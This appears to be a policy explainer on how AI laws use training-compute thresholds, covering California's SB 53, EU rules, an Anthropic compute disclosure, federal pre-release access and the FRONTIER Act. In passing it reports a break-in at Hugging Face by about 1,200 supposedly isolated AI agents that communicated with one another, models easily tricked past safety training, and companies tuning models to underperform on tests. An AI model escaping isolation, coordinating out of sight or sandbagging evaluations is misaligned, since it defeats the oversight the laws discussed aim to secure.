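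The Carnegie Endowment noted that California's SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or to trick into ignoring their safety training than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek later described V4 as three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Pretraining V4-Pro took about a tenth of SB 53's compute threshold.

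Distillation makes training compute totals harder to interpret, because the teacher model's training normally doesn't count towards the student's total. The EU does count computation that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. California's definition covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have different totals under EU and California law.

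Both places count post-training compute, but the total doesn't show how greatly a small amount of post-training can change a model. OpenAI's o3 scored well above GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index despite having a worse pretraining loss. A law that adds pretraining and post-training compute together treats 10²⁴ FLOP of training on extra web text the same as 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning.

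None of these thresholds includes compute used when people run the model. That compute increases when a model writes out a longer chain of reasoning or a company runs many copies at once. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to METR's August 2026 investigation. Their combined abilities depended partly on their number, which training-compute thresholds don't measure.

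Brookings also reports a worry that a sharp line gives companies a reason to stop just below it, or to organise their business to stay under the revenue line. This would be hard for outsiders to notice, because SB 53's public transparency reports don't have to include training compute and the EU's technical documentation goes to regulators on request.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

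On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that these included some models that had advanced the frontier, that some took considerably less compute, and that outsiders generally overestimated how much Anthropic used.

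People soon repeated the claim in a stronger form. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) applied it to Anthropic's frontier models "for the most part" and attributed it to the article in which Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. The claim came from a post by McCandlish on X. A reply to backslashN quotes that post, which refers to "most of the Claude models we released this year", including ones that had pushed the frontier. Most of a company's releases can be below the line while its largest model is above it. The commenter thought that the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that several Opus models used less.

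An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong page, puts Claude Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming 200,000 H100 chips or the equivalent ran for three months at 40% of their peak speed. McCandlish's statement doesn't rule this out, but his remark about overestimates is a reason for caution. The estimate starts from the chips a company might have had, and it may have used many of them for something else.

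According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed in a later post that his figure included post-training. California's law also counts post-training, so a figure for pretraining alone could have been below 10²⁶ while the total counted under the law was above it.

The disclosure also fits what Anthropic had said before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a note by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. At the price used above, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million, so the reported cost is consistent with a model below that threshold.

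If McCandlish's figures are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP excludes some of the world's most capable models. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used at least five times as much compute as most of the Claude models released in 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figures, but the company had little to gain by understating them. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and he used them to argue for rules that would cover more of its models.

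SB 53 might still apply to Anthropic. If the company has trained even one model above the 10²⁶ FLOP line, it is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But the safety framework and transparency reports that the law requires concern frontier models. A Claude model below the line could be more capable than a rival's frontier model and still need no transparency report. The New York law and the FRONTIER Act have the same gap because they use the same line.

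McCandlish also said that relying on this line had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also reports that SB 53 did not apply. But a lower compute line might not have brought the incident under the law, because SB 53 counts a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement but keeps the line at 10²⁶.

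When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

The proposal would close much of the gap for now. It would also cover many more models, but limiting it to large developers would exempt public projects such as Apertus if they grew past 10²⁵. It would do less about small developers with unusually efficient methods. McCandlish expects AI to do more of the research into better algorithms, which could make any fixed line out of date sooner. He therefore wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

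### Lines based on the company or on tests

Many laws already combine compute with company size. If a law covers every advanced model from companies with over $500 million in revenue, its coverage doesn't depend on how efficiently those companies train. Revenue is also easier to check than compute, since large companies have audited accounts. However, a revenue threshold can cover a wealthy company that builds only harmless models and miss a dangerous model from a new company with hardly any sales.

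*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Legislators nevertheless narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030.

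The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, and it has opened a public form for comments on them. The department can't change the size threshold on its own, but the legislature can use the review to correct it without waiting for an accident.

A line could instead depend on tested abilities, such as whether a model can find and exploit security flaws without help. This would be closest to the danger lawmakers care about, and it would apply however the developer achieved the ability. But the tests come after much of the training, evaluators can miss an ability, and a company can tune a model to do badly. Biden's order, which first adapted the Stanford term for legal use, already faced this difficulty. It defined its models partly by dangerous abilities but used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide who had to report.

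The EU's approach is a workable compromise. Training compute determines which providers must notify the Commission, but the Commission can also add a model trained with less compute or accept that one trained with more is harmless. This flexibility is useful only if the Commission has the expertise and access to judge individual models. The loss-based limits that Kaplan and Pachocki discussed are another option, but they have similar measurement problems.

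California's government is now considering rules for particular activities too. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommended state safety standards, independent testing both during training and before release, and the power to order emergency shutdowns. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful versions of itself. This would target the kind of acceleration that McCandlish described, which may not involve any unusually large training run.

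### Government access before release

The federal government tried another approach at the start of June 2026, when the White House issued an order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

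Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". According to Willison, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and suspended them three days later. The Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

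Access of this kind lets officials examine a particular model regardless of its training compute, and act within days. But when the rules are unpublished, companies can't plan for them and the public can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A published threshold is cruder, but companies can work out in advance whether it applies to them.

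### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace these arrangements with a statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill devoted to frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

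The bill classifies developers by revenue and AI spending as well as compute. A large frontier developer has trained a model above the compute threshold and has both had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The revenue threshold for a large developer is far below California's $500 million, so the bill would cover a company that has spent heavily on development but sold little. California would leave that company out of its stricter category.

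Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor each year. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The audit would check only whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

For very large developers, the bill adds an assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Organisations licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would carry it out. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An organisation could lose its licence if it approved models that later failed this standard, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give assessors a reason to be strict, but no test can settle how to weigh, for example,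 medical benefits against a small chance of a deadly attack.

The bill's rule for updating the thresholds looks badly out of date after McCandlish's disclosure. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the bill lets the Under Secretary only raise it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover most of the 2026 Claude models. The July text also misprints the threshold as 10 multiplied by 26, which read literally would cover any model trained with more than 260 operations.

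In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would bar the federal government from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk, so it could no longer use export controls for that reason in the way it used them in June. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

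The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees cleared 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

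Trahan outlined a revised version of the bill on 19 November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it treats AI that improves itself as a new category of catastrophic risk and sets a federal minimum for AI rules. They thought the bill might still have a chance, but expected states such as California to act faster. Neither chamber had passed it by 5 December, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
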